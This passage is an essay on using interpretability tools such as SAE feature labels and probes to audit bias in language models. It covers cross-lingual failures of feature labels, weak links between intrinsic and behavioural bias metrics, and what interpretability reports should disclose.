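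Even a label that fits English text can fail in other languages. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma-3-27B on 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. People write Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, so the script can change while the words stay the same. Karne selected features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described meaning rather than grammar or language. These features failed to activate on the same content up to four times as often in Serbian as in an English paraphrase, and up to 1.35 times as often in Cyrillic as in Latin letters.

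Karne points out that the factor of four is an upper bound, because the selection favoured features that work in English and Russian. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem. An auditor who relied on a feature labelled "violent content" could therefore miss more violence in some languages than in others, with nothing in the label to indicate this.

A researcher who wants to use a particular feature can test it by hand. For example, Gemma-2B-IT has a feature labeled "phrases related to hate crimes based on religion". The researcher could run the model on 20 sentences about arson at a mosque, 20 about arson at a warehouse and 20 about a wedding at a mosque to see whether the feature responds to the crime, the religion or the combination. Running the same sentences in Arabic or Hindi would show whether the label also holds in those languages.

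### From an association to a harm

Simbeck and Mahran suggest that a recommender system could inherit a link between religion and violence "without ever producing an explicitly biased sentence". This is possible, but they did not test one. Researchers have long studied whether bias inside a model predicts biased behaviour, and their results conflict.

Much of the early work used the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which measures whether the vectors for one group's words lie closer to certain attributes than another group's do. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared WEAT scores with biased results on practical tasks in several languages. They found a positive correlation only in very restricted settings, and in many cases found none or a negative one. They advise researchers not to rely on WEAT to measure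 a model's bias.

*Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) suggests that part of the problem was a mismatch between the measures. This re-analysis took the words for the internal measure from the tasks themselves, so that both measures concerned the same bias. The correlations were then moderate to high for WinoBias, which tests whether a system's gender stereotypes affect which person it matches to a pronoun, but still weak or absent for hate speech detection. Even with a WEAT score of 0, there was a gap of about 0.1 in F1 on WinoBias, so an internal score that showed no bias didn't mean fair behaviour.

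The choice of texts also matters. An earlier study found that an internal measure of gender bias correlated strongly with behaviour when both were measured on the same dataset. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) repeated the comparison with a different dataset for the internal measure, and the correlation disappeared (r² = 0.025). The internal measure may have correlated with behaviour only because it captured something specific to the first dataset.

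Findings for newer models are also mixed. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) describes weak or negligible correlations in some studies of fine-tuned models, but stronger ones in studies that adapted models through prompts or had them write summaries. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) used the same metrics for both sides of the comparison and found that biases in pre-trained models can transfer to later tasks.

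In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) ran the most direct comparison, using eight recent models and Chilean surnames that suggest different social classes. When forced to estimate a person's social status from a surname alone, seven of the eight models clearly gave elite surnames higher status than common ones. The gap was largest in Gemini 3.6 Flash, at 62 percentage points. Abdullah X then had the models score applications for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid, changing only the name. In five models, including Gemini, the effect of an elite surname was statistically equivalent to zero, within a margin of 0.1 standard deviations. The other three showed no consistent advantage for elite surnames.

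Across models, the strength of the association had a correlation of 0.20 with its effect on decisions. With only eight models, the 95% interval is about −0.6 to 0.8, so we can conclude almost nothing from it. The individual models are better evidence, because several had a strong association but almost no effect on decisions. However, the applications contained explicit qualifications for the models to score, which limited how much a surname could affect the result. A stereotype might have more influence when there is less evidence about the applicant. Abdullah X elicited the associations with prompts, so it doesn't directly test what a probe or an SAE would find.

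Reducing an association inside a model could make its behaviour worse. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) used activation patching to test whether Llama 3 8B models represent "black" and "white" as races or as colours when the prompt is ambiguous. According to its subtitle, alignment increases implicit bias "by reducing awareness of race". An auditor who counted racial associations inside such a model could mistake the reduced awareness for an improvement.

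None of these studies examined Islam and violence, but they suggest that an internal measure is more likely to predict behaviour when it closely matches the decision being studied. The sentence "This is a mosque" bears little resemblance to any decision about a Muslim. A better study would have the model assess the same asylum claim or flagged post once with a Muslim name and once with a Christian name. If the decisions differed, the researcher could remove the features that Islam shares with violence and check whether the difference disappeared.

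### What developers can add

Outside researchers can't read the activations of most commercial models, which is one reason to study associations through prompts. Developers can both read activations and prompt the model, but when Anthropic steered features inside Claude 3 Sonnet, it still measured the model's political stance from its answers.

Political even-handedness should be measured in a model's answers, because it concerns how the model treats people and positions on different sides. A probe reading near zero wouldn't show that a model is even-handed, since zero didn't correspond to neutral text in either Kim and colleagues' probes or Tam's. Internal measurements would be more useful for explaining an uneven result. If a model refused to joke about one party but not the other, a developer could compare the features active on the two requests, then change them to see which caused the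 refusal. Publishing the scores for the answers alongside the internal finding would let readers judge whether that finding matters.

### What a report should state

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to report the scope of a claim, its uncertainty and the alternatives they tested it against. It notes that several of the controls take a single run of the model or less. For studies of religion, violence, geography and politics, a report should state:

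- The prompts, with every word list and template, including any the researchers tried and dropped.
- The source of the labels, how far people dispute them, and what a simple baseline scores, such as party, country or word counts.
- How many heads, layers, features and settings the researchers tried, with the final score on data they didn't use to choose among them.
- The controls: neutral prompts, shuffled labels and a network with random weights.
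- The uncertainty, calculated by resampling whole lawmakers, authors or religious terms and not individual texts.
- All the models tried, including those where the result failed, and which of them are related.
- Any causal test, with a random intervention of the same size and the number of outputs that moved the wrong way. If there was no such test, the abstract should describe the concept as decodable and not as something the model uses.
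- For SAE features, the exact dictionary and feature number, and how the label did on new texts.
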